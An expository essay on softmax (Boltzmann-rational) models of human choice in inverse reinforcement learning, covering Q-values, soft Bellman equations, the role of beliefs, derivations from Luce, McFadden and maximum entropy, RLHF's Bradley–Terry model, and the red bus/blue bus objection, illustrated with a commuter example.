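# Softmax-rational models of human choice and what behaviour reveals about a person's beliefs

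## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and how the softmax model works

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives a numerical reward and learns by trial and error how to collect more of it. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Engineers use it to teach robots tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to write down as a goal, biologists have used it to study animals, and economists do much the same under the name dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, based on 110 million Google Maps trips. The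 model captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Inferring what people want from their actions requires a model of how wants lead to actions. The usual model, softmax, assumes that people mostly choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and that large mistakes are rarer than small ones. But how good an option looks to someone depends on what they want and what they think will happen if they choose it, and an observer can't see either.

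### A commute as a decision problem

A woman who commutes by train might have a choice each morning between a slow direct train and a fast train that involves a change. The direct train always gets her to work on time. The fast one gets her there early if the connecting train waits for it, which happens on 80 percent of mornings, and late if it doesn't.

The standard model for this is a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations she can be in: at the home station, or at the office early, on time or late. Its actions are the things she can do in a state, here taking one of the two trains. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. The fast train's two outcomes have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the direct train's only outcome has probability 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action,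 not on how she got there. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action for how much she values it, for example 5 for arriving early, 2 for on time and 0 for late. The discount factor, gamma or γ, is the weight on reward one step later. Here it is 0.5, which is far too low for a real commuter but keeps the arithmetic simple. Her policy is the probability that she takes each action in each state, for instance taking the fast train four mornings in five.

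These pieces determine the Q-value of an action, which is the total future reward a person expects from taking it and then continuing as planned. The rest of the theory depends on this quantity. The commuter collects her reward at the office, one step after boarding, so it counts half. The direct train has a Q-value of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The fast train has a Q-value of 0.5 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) = 2. Someone who always took the best action would take the fast train every day.

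A longer journey has further choices along the way, and the Q-value has to take them in. With P for the dynamics, R for the reward and s′ for the next state:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

V(s) = max_b Q(s, b)

This is the Bellman equation. V(s), the value of a state, is the Q-value of the best action available there. Each Q-value therefore depends on the Q-values at the next step, and a computer can solve for all of them together.

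### From behaviour back to reward

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in a short conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ramachandran and Amir restate it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) as the task of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the analyst knows the whole decision process except the reward, and that the observed behaviour is optimal.

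Ng and Russell also faced the problem that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme case, a constant reward. If every outcome is worth the same, anything the commuter does is optimal. Ng and Russell's heuristic was to prefer, among the reward functions that fit, one that puts the observed policy as far ahead of the alternatives as possible.

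Optimality is a poor assumption about people, who make mistakes and have limited information and limited powers of thought, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An optimal policy also generally picks the same action every time in a given state, so it cannot explain why real people in the same state choose differently, as Rawat and Rust note. Suppose the commuter takes the fast train on four mornings and the direct one on the fifth. If she is perfectly optimal, the two trains must be exactly tied. Any reward function on which the fast train is better, however slightly, gives the fifth morning's choice a probability of zero and is ruled out, so one slip cancels what the other four mornings seemed to show. An analyst needs a model in which people sometimes choose worse actions, but choose an action less often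 the worse it is.

### The softmax formula

The model that nearly everyone reaches for makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here π is the policy, β (beta) is the rationality parameter, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions so that the probabilities add to one. People who choose this way are called softmax-rational, or Boltzmann-rational after the distribution of the same form in physics. Several different arguments lead to this exponential form, including ones based on the cost of information and on tastes that the observer cannot see.

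For the commuter, the Q-values are 2 for the fast train and 1 for the alternative. At β = 0 both exponentials equal 1, so she takes the fast train with probability 0.50. At β = 1 the probability is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, and at β = 3 it is 0.95. As β grows without limit, the probability approaches 1, so the optimal commuter is a limiting case of the model.

Ramachandran and Amir apply this formula to the inverse problem, treating every observed choice as evidence about the reward function. They call the parameter the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Their method starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function. For each candidate, it computes the optimal Q-values and then the probability that someone with those Q-values would have made the observed choices. Bayes' theorem combines this probability with the prior to give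 a new probability for each candidate. A choice that is suboptimal under a reward function is now weak evidence against that function, whereas before it ruled the function out. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions, which suits the problem because more than one reward function usually fits the choices.

One consequence of the formula does much of the work in what follows. Divide the probability of one action by that of another in the same state. The denominators are identical and cancel, leaving exp(β Q(s, a)) / exp(β Q(s, a′)). Take logarithms:

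log [ π(a | s) / π(a′ | s) ] = β [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) ]

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two choices, which an observer can estimate by counting. If the commuter takes the fast train on 73 mornings in 100, the log-odds are log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1, so β times the gap between the trains' Q-values is also about 1. The observer learns only about the gap, because adding 10 to both Q-values would not change her behaviour. The observer also can't separate β from the gap, since β = 1 with a gap of 1 fits the counts exactly as well as β = 2 with a gap of 0.5. For this reason, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the common practice of fixing the temperature, 1/β, at 1 and measuring rewards in those units.

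The identity also implies that when β is above zero, the log-odds have the same sign as the gap. Softmax noise can therefore make someone pick the worse of two options quite often, but never more often than the better one. If the commuter takes the direct train most mornings, then on this model it has the higher Q-value by her own estimate.

(A warning for anyone going on to the sources: Rawat and Rust write β for the discount factor and σ for the temperature, and Skalse and Abate call β itself a temperature, where most authors keep that word for its inverse.)

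### Ordinary and soft Q-values

The formula doesn't specify which Q-values to use, and researchers use two kinds. One is the optimal Q-value from the Bellman equation above. Skalse and Abate reserve the name "Boltzmann-rational" for this version. Oddly, using the max in the Bellman equation means assuming that the commuter will choose perfectly from the next step onwards, even though she is choosing noisily now.

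The other version, which goes by the name of maximum causal entropy, lets her later choices follow the same softmax rule as her present one. Its soft Q-values solve the soft Bellman equation:

Q_soft(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V_soft(s′) ]

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s, b))

This is the usual recursion with the hard maximum replaced by a "log-sum-exp", a kind of soft maximum (*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The soft maximum is always at least as high as the true maximum and converges to it as β grows.

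A line of algebra shows what has gone into it. Taking logs of the softmax formula gives V_soft(s) = Q_soft(s, a) − (1/β) log π(a | s), and this holds for every action. Average it over the actions, using the policy's own probabilities, and the result is

V_soft(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q_soft(s, a) + (1/β) H(s)

where H(s), the entropy, measures how spread out her choices are in that state. It is zero if she is certain to do one thing and log n if she is equally likely to do any of n things. So a soft value has two parts: what she will get on average, slips included, and a bonus for states in which she spreads her choices.

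The bonus can reverse a prediction. Consider a version of the example with no discounting, in which the connecting train always waits and only her own conduct matters. If she takes the fast train, at the interchange she can walk straight across the platform, which is worth 2, or stop for coffee and miss the connection, which is worth −2. On the direct train she can read or doze, and the journey is worth 1.5 either way. The ordinary Q-values are 2 for the fast train and 1.5 for the direct train, so at β = 1 the model predicts that she takes the fast train 62 percent of the time. The soft Q-values are log(e² + e⁻²) = 2.02 and log(2e^1.5) = 2.19, which lowers the prediction to 46 percent. At β = 3 the direct train's bonus is a third as large, and both versions favour the fast train, at 82 percent with ordinary Q-values and 69 percent with soft ones.

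The reversal depends on the soft version's bonus for having options, because a commuter who only allowed for her own mistakes would still prefer the fast train. Skalse and Abate offer a similar choice of trains as a reason to take the soft version seriously, since a person of limited abilities may well prefer a direct connection to a slightly faster route with changes that she could miss. In our example, at β = 1, the commuter would stop for coffee less than 2 percent of the time. Allowing for that lowers the value of the interchange from 2 to about 1.93, which is still well above the direct train's 1.5. The direct train comes out ahead only when the soft version adds a bonus of log 2, or 0.69, for being free to read or doze.

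The bonus also depends on how the analyst divides up the options. If they split "read" into "read a novel" and "read the paper", the direct train becomes more attractive in the model, though nothing about the journey has changed. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example in which two actions have equal value but one leads to twice as many optimal paths. An ordinary Boltzmann policy picks each action equally often, while a soft policy picks the one with more paths twice as often as the other. Raising β does not remove this preference when the paths are exactly tied, because the formula divides the bonus by β and then multiplies it by β, so β cancels out.

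*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a starker example, about learning algorithms rather than people. From a starting point, half of the possible actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the actions give a reward of 1 and the rest give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The best plan is to enter the good state and choose one of the actions that give 1. But the soft value is roughly −0.6 for the good state and −0.3 for the bad one, because the actions in the bad state are all equally good, which makes the entropy bonus there large. An algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy settled on the bad state, while one that maximises reward alone found the good one.

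In other cases the choice of version hardly matters. The two versions are identical for a single decision with nothing after it, and they nearly agree when the bonus is much the same wherever the person goes. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) compares them on an open grid with walls only at the edge, where the task is to walk to a goal. The two sets of values differ greatly in absolute size, but the differences between actions are similar, and both policies produce sensible paths.

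So the versions differ when some options are forgiving and others demand precision, and an analyst who uses the wrong one can then get a preference backwards. Suppose the commuter chooses by soft Q-values at β = 1, taking the fast train 46 percent of the time. An analyst using ordinary Q-values would conclude that the direct journey is worth about 0.17 more to her than the fast one, when it is actually worth 0.5 less.

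### Where beliefs enter

Both versions contain the dynamics P, and so far it has gone without saying whose dynamics these are. The probabilities that govern where the commuter ends up are the real ones. The probabilities that govern what she chooses are the ones in her head, because a Q-value is what a person expects from an action. The equation for her choices should therefore read

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P_believed(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

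where P_believed stands for her believed dynamics, the dynamics she acts on, which may differ from the real ones. They come in twice, once in the sum over next states and again inside V(s′), whose own value rests on what she thinks will follow from her later actions. A false belief about the last leg of a journey can thus change what she does at the start.

In standard IRL, the analyst uses the real dynamics for P. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), who work with the soft version, write in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that earlier work "assumes T is the true dynamics of the real world", where T is their symbol for P. The assumption can fail, and they give the example of a driver who skids on an icy road because the car does not respond as the driver expects. Economists call the assumption that beliefs match reality "rational expectations". Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption.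 It is practical because an analyst with enough data on what follows what can estimate the real dynamics and then treat the person's beliefs as known.

In the first commute, the connection holds on 80 percent of mornings, but suppose the commuter thinks it holds on 20 percent. To her, the fast train is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.5 and the direct train is worth 1, so at β = 3 she goes direct 82 percent of the time. An analyst who knows β and the real timetable applies the log-odds identity and correctly finds that the fast train is worth 0.5 less to her than the direct train, but then mistakenly uses the real 80 percent in place of her 20 percent. If the rewards for on time and late are held at 2 and 0, the fast train is then worth 0.5 only if the reward for arriving early is 1.25, which implies that she would rather be on time than early. Alternatively, the analyst might keep the early reward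 at 5 and conclude that she dislikes changing trains, with a penalty of 1.5 per change. Both explanations reproduce her choices exactly, but both are wrong about what she wants.

People can be wrong about the current state as well as about dynamics, meaning how actions work. The commuter may know how often the connection waits and still board the fast train, unaware that the operator has cancelled the connection that day. The earlier definition of a policy doesn't allow for this, because it makes her choice depend on the actual state rather than on what she believes the state to be. The usual solution is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a person assigns a probability to each state she might be in, updates those probabilities as incomplete evidence arrives, and acts on them. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) models both kinds of belief. Its agent tracks an uncertain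 world in this way and may also hold wrong assumptions about how the task works. In a foraging task, the method recovered the assumptions and rewards of simulated agents.

A belief about the state can change from minute to minute, and a glance at the departure board corrects it. A belief about the dynamics affects every decision of the same type and may last for years, particularly if acting on it keeps the person away from the evidence. Someone who never takes the fast train, for example, never sees how often the connection waits. The distinction is partly a modelling choice, since treating "the connection is reliable" as a hidden fact about the world turns a belief about the dynamics into one about the state. What the person could see when choosing still matters to the observer, however the belief is classified. Russell's original statement of the problem included the agent's sensory inputs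 in the data, but most later work used a simpler version, with a known state and known dynamics, that leaves them out.

Researchers take three views of a commuter like this one. The first treats errors as noise, which β accounts for, and assumes her beliefs are close to the truth, so if she consistently favours the direct train, it is because she prefers it. The second is that errors come from false beliefs, and that she would love to be early but is acting sensibly on a mistaken idea of the connection. The third is that her choices alone are not enough to decide between these explanations, because they fit a well-informed traveller who hates changing trains just as well as a misinformed one who doesn't mind it.

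## The case for treating human error as softmax noise

Suppose the commuter prefers the fast train but takes the direct one about one morning in four. On the view that errors are noise, β fully explains those mornings. One main reason to hold this view is that researchers who started from quite different assumptions about why choices vary arrived at the same softmax formula. The other is that the formula is easy to compute with and can model almost any behaviour that depends on a person's preferences, including hitting a robot's off switch.

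The derivations differ, though, about what happens on the fourth morning. She may have made a mistake, had a good reason that the observer couldn't see, or decided that the choice wasn't worth much thought.

### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave an early derivation in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). He assumed that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, a condition now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If the commuter takes the fast train three times as often as the direct one, she should still do so after the operator adds a bus, even if she takes both trains less often. It follows that each option has a fixed weight, and that the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of everything on offer.

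Softmax also needs the weights to be exponentials of the values. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, sets out the step, which is also in Luce's book. Assume that the odds between two options depend only on the gap between their Q-values, and write ψ(d) for the odds at a gap of d. With three options a, b and c, the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so

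ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

If a gap of 1 makes an option twice as likely as its rival, a gap of 2 must make it four times as likely, and a gap of 3 eight times. The only increasing functions that turn addition into multiplication in this way are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β, which gives the softmax rule.

The argument needs the third option because, with only two, any increasing function of the utility gap satisfies IIA. The axiom constrains only how often people choose each option, so it leaves open why their choices vary.

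### Motives the observer cannot see

Economists usually derive softmax without assuming that people make mistakes. In the random utility model that Daniel McFadden published in 1973, the full value of an option is Q(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the person sees and the observer doesn't. For the commuter, the shock might come from a heavy bag one day and a novel to finish the next. She always takes the option with the highest total, and her choices look random only to someone who can't see the shocks.

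Softmax follows if the shocks are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a shock below x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)). Suppose the total for option a comes to x. Option a wins if every rival's total is lower, and for each rival b the probability of that is exp(−exp(−(x − Q(b))/σ)). Multiplying these probabilities together adds up the inner exponentials, and averaging over all the values that x might take leaves

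P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/σ)

This is softmax with β = 1/σ. The direct train is worth 1 to the commuter and the other train is worth 2, so she goes direct when the direct train's shock exceeds the other's by more than 1. At σ = 1 that happens on 27 percent of mornings, and on those mornings she is right to go direct. A low β here means she has strong motives the observer has missed.

The Gumbel distribution has a justification beyond convenience. As Pitis recounts, John Yellott proved in 1977 that it is the only noise distribution that satisfies IIA when shocks are independent and identically distributed and there are at least three options.

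John Rust extended the model to sequences of choices in 1987, in a study of when a bus company's maintenance manager, Harold Zurcher, replaced engines. Zurcher could see things about an engine that its mileage didn't show. As Rawat and Rust explain, the extension assumes that the shocks are fresh each time, so today's shock affects tomorrow only through what the person does today. The result is the soft Bellman equation. In Rust's model, the entropy bonus is naturally read as real enjoyment, such as the 0.69 that the direct train gained because the commuter could read or doze. Some days she would rather read and some days doze, and the better of the two is worth 0.69 more on average than either alone.

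This argument relies heavily on the assumption that each choice gets a fresh shock. A heavy bag makes changing trains unpleasant for a day, but a bad knee does so every morning, so its effect doesn't average out. If the analyst leaves such a motive out of the reward function, it will distort another estimate, most likely the value of arriving early.

### The analyst's own ignorance

A third derivation starts from what the analyst doesn't know. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled taxi drivers' routes. They described each route by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these. A model whose routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes then earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. But many probability distributions over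 routes match those average features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some routes over others without support from the data.

To find it, maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) over distributions P, where ζ is a route, while holding the average features at their observed values. The standard method attaches a multiplier θ to each feature. Setting the derivative to zero gives log P(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) + constant, where f(ζ) lists the route's features, so

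P(ζ) ∝ exp(θ · f(ζ))

The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights, with β absorbed into them.

This works when actions have certain outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, the model must not let choices depend on what the person can't yet know, such as whether a commuter's connection will wait. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore measured the entropy of each choice given only what has happened so far, which leads to softmax over soft Q-values. They also proved that if an adversary may pick any true policy for the person that matches the observed averages, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case prediction loss. The loss is the average of minus the log of the probability the policy gave to what the person did. More recently, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field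 Games with Average Reward* (2026) adopts the principle as the least biased way to explain an expert's behaviour.

The randomness in this derivation reflects the analyst's uncertainty. Even if a driver followed a fixed rule that the features don't capture, softmax would still be the cautious prediction. The derivation is therefore a good argument for using the formula, but it gives no reason to think that people choose by it.

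Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the same mathematics to model mistakes. They draw on Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. The analyst assumes only that a person's reward falls short of the best possible by an average of ε. The highest-entropy distribution that fits this assumption is softmax, and each ε corresponds to one β. For the commuter, β = 1 means an average shortfall of 0.27 a morning, and β = 3 means 0.05. A shortfall of zero requires an infinite β, and someone who does worse than chance has a negative β. This is a loose reading of Simon. His satisficer takes an option above some threshold, whereas this person only has to meet the threshold on average and may sometimes choose something terrible.

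### The cost of thinking

Someone might also choose imperfectly because choosing well takes effort. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) borrowed the mathematics of thermodynamics to model this. The person starts from a default policy π₀, which is what they would do without thinking, and pays for departing from it. The price is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They therefore maximise

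Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − (1/β) Σ_a π(a) log [ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

Setting the derivative to zero gives π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(βQ(a)). When thinking takes little effort, β is large and the person nearly always finds the best option, but when it takes a lot, they stick with the default.

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) derived a similar formula from the cost of information. In Rawat and Rust's summary, the person first decides how much to find out about the options, at a cost measured by entropy, and then chooses. If they gather information in the best way, their choice probabilities take the softmax form. Rawat and Rust point out that the model covers a single decision. Extending it to a sequence of decisions would require tracking how the person's beliefs change as they learn.

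These models give plain softmax only if the default treats all the options alike. Suppose the commuter's habit is to take the direct train on 80 percent of mornings. At β = 1 the weights are 0.2 × e² = 1.48 for the fast train and 0.8 × e = 2.17 for the direct one, so she takes the fast train only 40 percent of the time, although it is worth more to her. Under plain softmax the more frequent choice is always the more valuable one, so an analyst who ignores the default will wrongly conclude that she prefers the direct train. In Matějka and McKay's model the default depends on what the person believed about the options before looking into them, so a model meant to describe noise also depends on the person's beliefs.

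### Pitis's axioms

In July 2026, Pitis addressed a problem with the soft Bellman equation, which seems to clearly violate standard expected utility theory. Under that theory, a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, but the equation adds an entropy bonus to that average.

Pitis answers by separating chance from choice. The averaging rule holds for chance events, such as whether the connecting train waits. But having a choice of trains may be worth more to the commuter than a lottery with the same odds, because she could always change her mind. Pitis assumes that the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their Q-values, and that better actions are more likely. By Luce's argument, her choice probabilities then follow softmax. Two more conditions apply to the value of having the choice: improving an option never makes the whole menu worse, and the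 probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.

The last condition, which is new, fixes the size of the bonus. The value of a menu can't depend on the order in which someone adds the options, so adding dozing and then a crossword must give the same total as adding the crossword first. Pitis shows that, given softmax probabilities, this holds only if losing an option chosen with probability p lowers the menu's value by −(1/β) log(1 − p). Reading and dozing each have a probability of one half, so at β = 1 losing either lowers the value by log 2, or 0.69, as before. Adding up a menu one option at a time then gives the soft value exactly.

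Nobody makes an error in this account. Pitis presents the axioms as a guide to how an artificial agent should choose, and contrasts this with Luce's aim of describing people. Pitis also calls the new condition a strong assumption on which much of the result depends, and notes that the theorem assumes the value of choice without explaining it. The argument is an elegant defence of the formula, but it only indirectly supports softmax as a model of human mistakes.

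### How much the agreement is worth

Most of the derivations of softmax depend on IIA, and those would fail together if people violate it. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for softmax than it would be if they were independent, though Pitis treats it as evidence that the form is important. Luce and Pitis assume IIA directly, and Yellott's theorem shows that assuming Gumbel shocks amounts to the same thing. The other derivations rely on Shannon entropy or a close relative of it, which isn't a neutral choice either. In a numerical test, Pitis fixed the values of two actions, varied the values of the others 500 times, and repeated this for a family of entropy measures. The odds between the two actions stayed constant, as IIA requires, only with Shannon entropy.

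The derivations also have different implications for how a machine should help. If the commuter goes direct by mistake, an assistant that steers her to the fast train helps her. If she goes direct because she has a heavy bag that day, the assistant is a nuisance. If she was avoiding the effort of thinking, she might like the advice but not a long explanation. All three cases can produce the same choice frequencies and the same β.

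### How softmax entered inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir brought the formula into IRL in 2007 because it is "easy to reason with". Their algorithm moves randomly through the space of reward functions and uses only the ratio of two probabilities at each step, so the normalising constant, which is very hard to compute, cancels out. They also showed that Ng and Russell's original algorithm is a special case of theirs, with an optimal expert and a particular prior.

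Their experiments give some evidence that the model can work even when errors aren't softmax. They generated random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and simulated two kinds of flawed agent, neither of which chose by softmax. One learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The softmax method recovered the agents' rewards substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Both agents were close to optimal, however, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well the method works for people who are badly wrong.

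In cognitive science, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum made a similar proposal in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). They modelled how an onlooker infers someone's goal from their movements, assuming that the onlooker treats that person as a roughly rational planner. If they are right, people use something like this model to interpret each other, but that wouldn't show that the model accurately describes how people act.

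Fitting the model is simple too. In Ziebart and colleagues' version, the direction in which to adjust the weights is the observed features minus the predicted ones. If the taxis cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. When each action has only one possible outcome, there are also no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

The best practical argument for the noise view is that a learner can outperform its teacher. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues tested this on a simulated helicopter. They added noise to the actions of a good hovering controller and recorded five short flights. An earlier method, which looked for a reward under which the flights were optimal, did badly because no such reward existed. The maximum causal entropy method recovered a cost function, and the best controller for that cost function flew at least as well as the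 demonstrations. Because the experimenters had added the noise themselves, the experiment shows only that the method works if the noise view is true.

### Comparisons, corrections and stops

A robot can learn about someone's preferences from much more than demonstrations. The main contribution of Jeon and colleagues was to show that softmax can model many kinds of human feedback in the same way. An analyst has to specify the options the person had and what each one means for the robot's behaviour. The softmax formula then gives the probability of what the person actually did.

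| Feedback | What the person chooses from | What an option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory they could have shown | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Stop | Switching off or doing nothing | Standing still from now on, or carrying on as planned |
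| Instruction | Every instruction the robot understands | Any of the trajectories that fit the words, with equal probability |

In the off-switch problem, a person can stop a robot or let it carry out its plan. If stopping it is worth 0 to the person and the plan is worth either 2 or −2, then at β = 1 they press the switch 88 percent of the time when the plan is bad and 12 percent of the time when it is good. One press therefore multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by about 7.4. The robot also learns something about other plans with the same features, so it can avoid the next mistake without being stopped.

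The formula makes it easy to combine different kinds of feedback as well. If they are independent given the reward, the robot multiplies their probabilities. In simulations on grids of coloured squares, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most useful feedback at first and that comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. (They used the limiting case of a perfectly rational person for this test.)

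The kind of feedback a person picks can also be informative. In another simulation, a person could either stop a robot or push it onto a new path near some lava. When every push would have sent the robot through the lava, a robot that took this into account learned more from being stopped than one that didn't. But this extra inference depends on the person having weighed the alternatives. When the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random and the robot assumed the choice was deliberate, its beliefs ended up far from what they should have been. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that when the options aren't listed, as in a demonstration or a push, the analyst has to guess what they were and may guess wrong.

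The most widely used version of this approach is in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is softmax with two options:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r₁ − r₂)))

The developers next train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for moving away from where it started. Ideally, the trained model would choose a with probability proportional to π₀(a) exp(βQ(a)), the same formula that came from the effort of thinking. So the exponential appears in RLHF both as an assumption about the people and as a consequence of how developers train the model.

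Luce's argument gives the least support to the first use, because every comparison there has only two options. With two options, IIA doesn't require the exponential, as Pitis notes. Other curves that rise with the gap would also work. The assumption starts to matter when the reward model has to rank many responses at once.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Gerard Debreu raised the main objection to softmax's form in a 1960 review of Luce's book. It is now best known as the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose a traveller can drive or take a blue bus, and values the two equally. Softmax gives each a probability of one half. The bus company then paints half of its buses red, and the traveller doesn't care about colour. Softmax now treats the car, the red bus and the blue bus as three options of equal value and gives each a probability of one third. The predicted chance of taking a bus has risen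 from 50 to 67 percent, although only the colour of some buses has changed. A sensible prediction would be 50 percent for the car and 25 percent for each colour of bus.

IIA forces the wrong answer because it requires the odds between the car and the blue bus to stay at one to one, as they were before the red bus appeared. In random utility terms, the mistake is to give the two buses independent shocks, since whatever puts the traveller in the mood for a bus this morning applies to both colours.

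The same error affects inference. If the traveller drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time, they choose the car twice as often as the red bus. An analyst who applies softmax with β = 1 concludes that driving is worth 0.69 more than the bus, even though the traveller is indifferent. More data won't fix this, because the estimate converges to 0.69 instead of zero.

In Pitis's version for language models, eleven responses to a prompt are equally good, but ten are paraphrases of each other and one is different. Softmax gives the paraphrases a combined 91 percent of the probability. Pitis also cites Xu and colleagues (2023), who showed that near-duplicates can make a reward model trained under the Bradley–Terry assumption systematically misrank responses.

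In 1978 McFadden proposed the nested logit model as a remedy. The analyst sorts similar options into groups, and the person chooses a group and then an option within it, with a separate β for each stage. If β is 1 between groups and 4 within the bus group, the chance of taking a bus is 54 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as the β within the group grows. The default weights in the cost-of-thinking models are another remedy. If the bus has half of the default weight and the two colours of bus split that half between them, their total share stays at 50 percent. Either way, the analyst has to know in advance that the two buses are really one option.

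### Near-duplicate trajectories

A robot arm or a person walking across a room can follow endless slightly different paths. Some paths have many near-duplicates, while others, such as one through a narrow gap, have few. Softmax over paths therefore favours regions with many similar paths, simply because they contain more options.

Researchers haven't always seen this as a fault. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues gave an example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Softmax over whole routes gives each route a third of the probability, while softmax over individual turns, which Ramachandran and Amir used, gives 50 percent to the separate route and 25 percent to each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues considered the second result a defect because they thought routes of equal value should be equally likely. But under Debreu's objection, 50, 25 and 25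 is the right split if the two routes that share a road are nearly the same.

They supported their preference with data from 25 taxi drivers, whom they tracked around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks. This gave them about 13,000 trips over a network of more than 300,000 road segments, and they tested the models on 7,403 trips they had set aside. The most likely route in the whole-route model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 79 percent of its distance on average, compared with 77 percent for the turn-by-turn model and 72 percent for a model that picked the fastest route. The differences are statistically significant but small. The test also didn't separate trips with many near-duplicate routes from trips with few, so it doesn't settle whether drivers treat similar routes as one.

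Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested that question in *LESS is More*. They asked people online to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw a path to the left of the obstacle, its mirror image to the right, and a path straight through the obstacle as an attention check. Of those who chose one of the other two paths, 47.5 percent went left. A second group of 37 people saw the same options plus two more paths on the right, just as short as the first. Softmax predicts that the share going left would fall to 23 percent, but it fell only to 41 percent.

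Their alternative, LESS, divides each trajectory's softmax weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a trajectory and s measures how similar two trajectories are in their features. For the traveller, the car is similar only to itself, so its weight is 1, while each bus is similar to itself and its twin, so its weight is one half. The resulting probabilities are 50, 25 and 25 percent. On the grid, LESS predicts that 47.5 percent of people will still go left. The observed 41 percent doesn't differ significantly from that, but it does differ significantly from plain softmax's 23 percent. The study was small and the task artificial, and neither model explained why people liked one of the three right-hand paths more than the others. Still, the result is clear evidence against plain softmax in the kind of case where, according to the objection, it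 should fail.

Bobu and colleagues then looked at how the difference affects inference. Softmax inference gives too little weight to a demonstration in a crowded region, because so many alternatives would have been nearly as good, and too much to one in a sparse region. They simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and found, as one would expect, that each model recovered rewards best from demonstrations of its own kind. The case for LESS therefore depends on whether people really choose the way it assumes.

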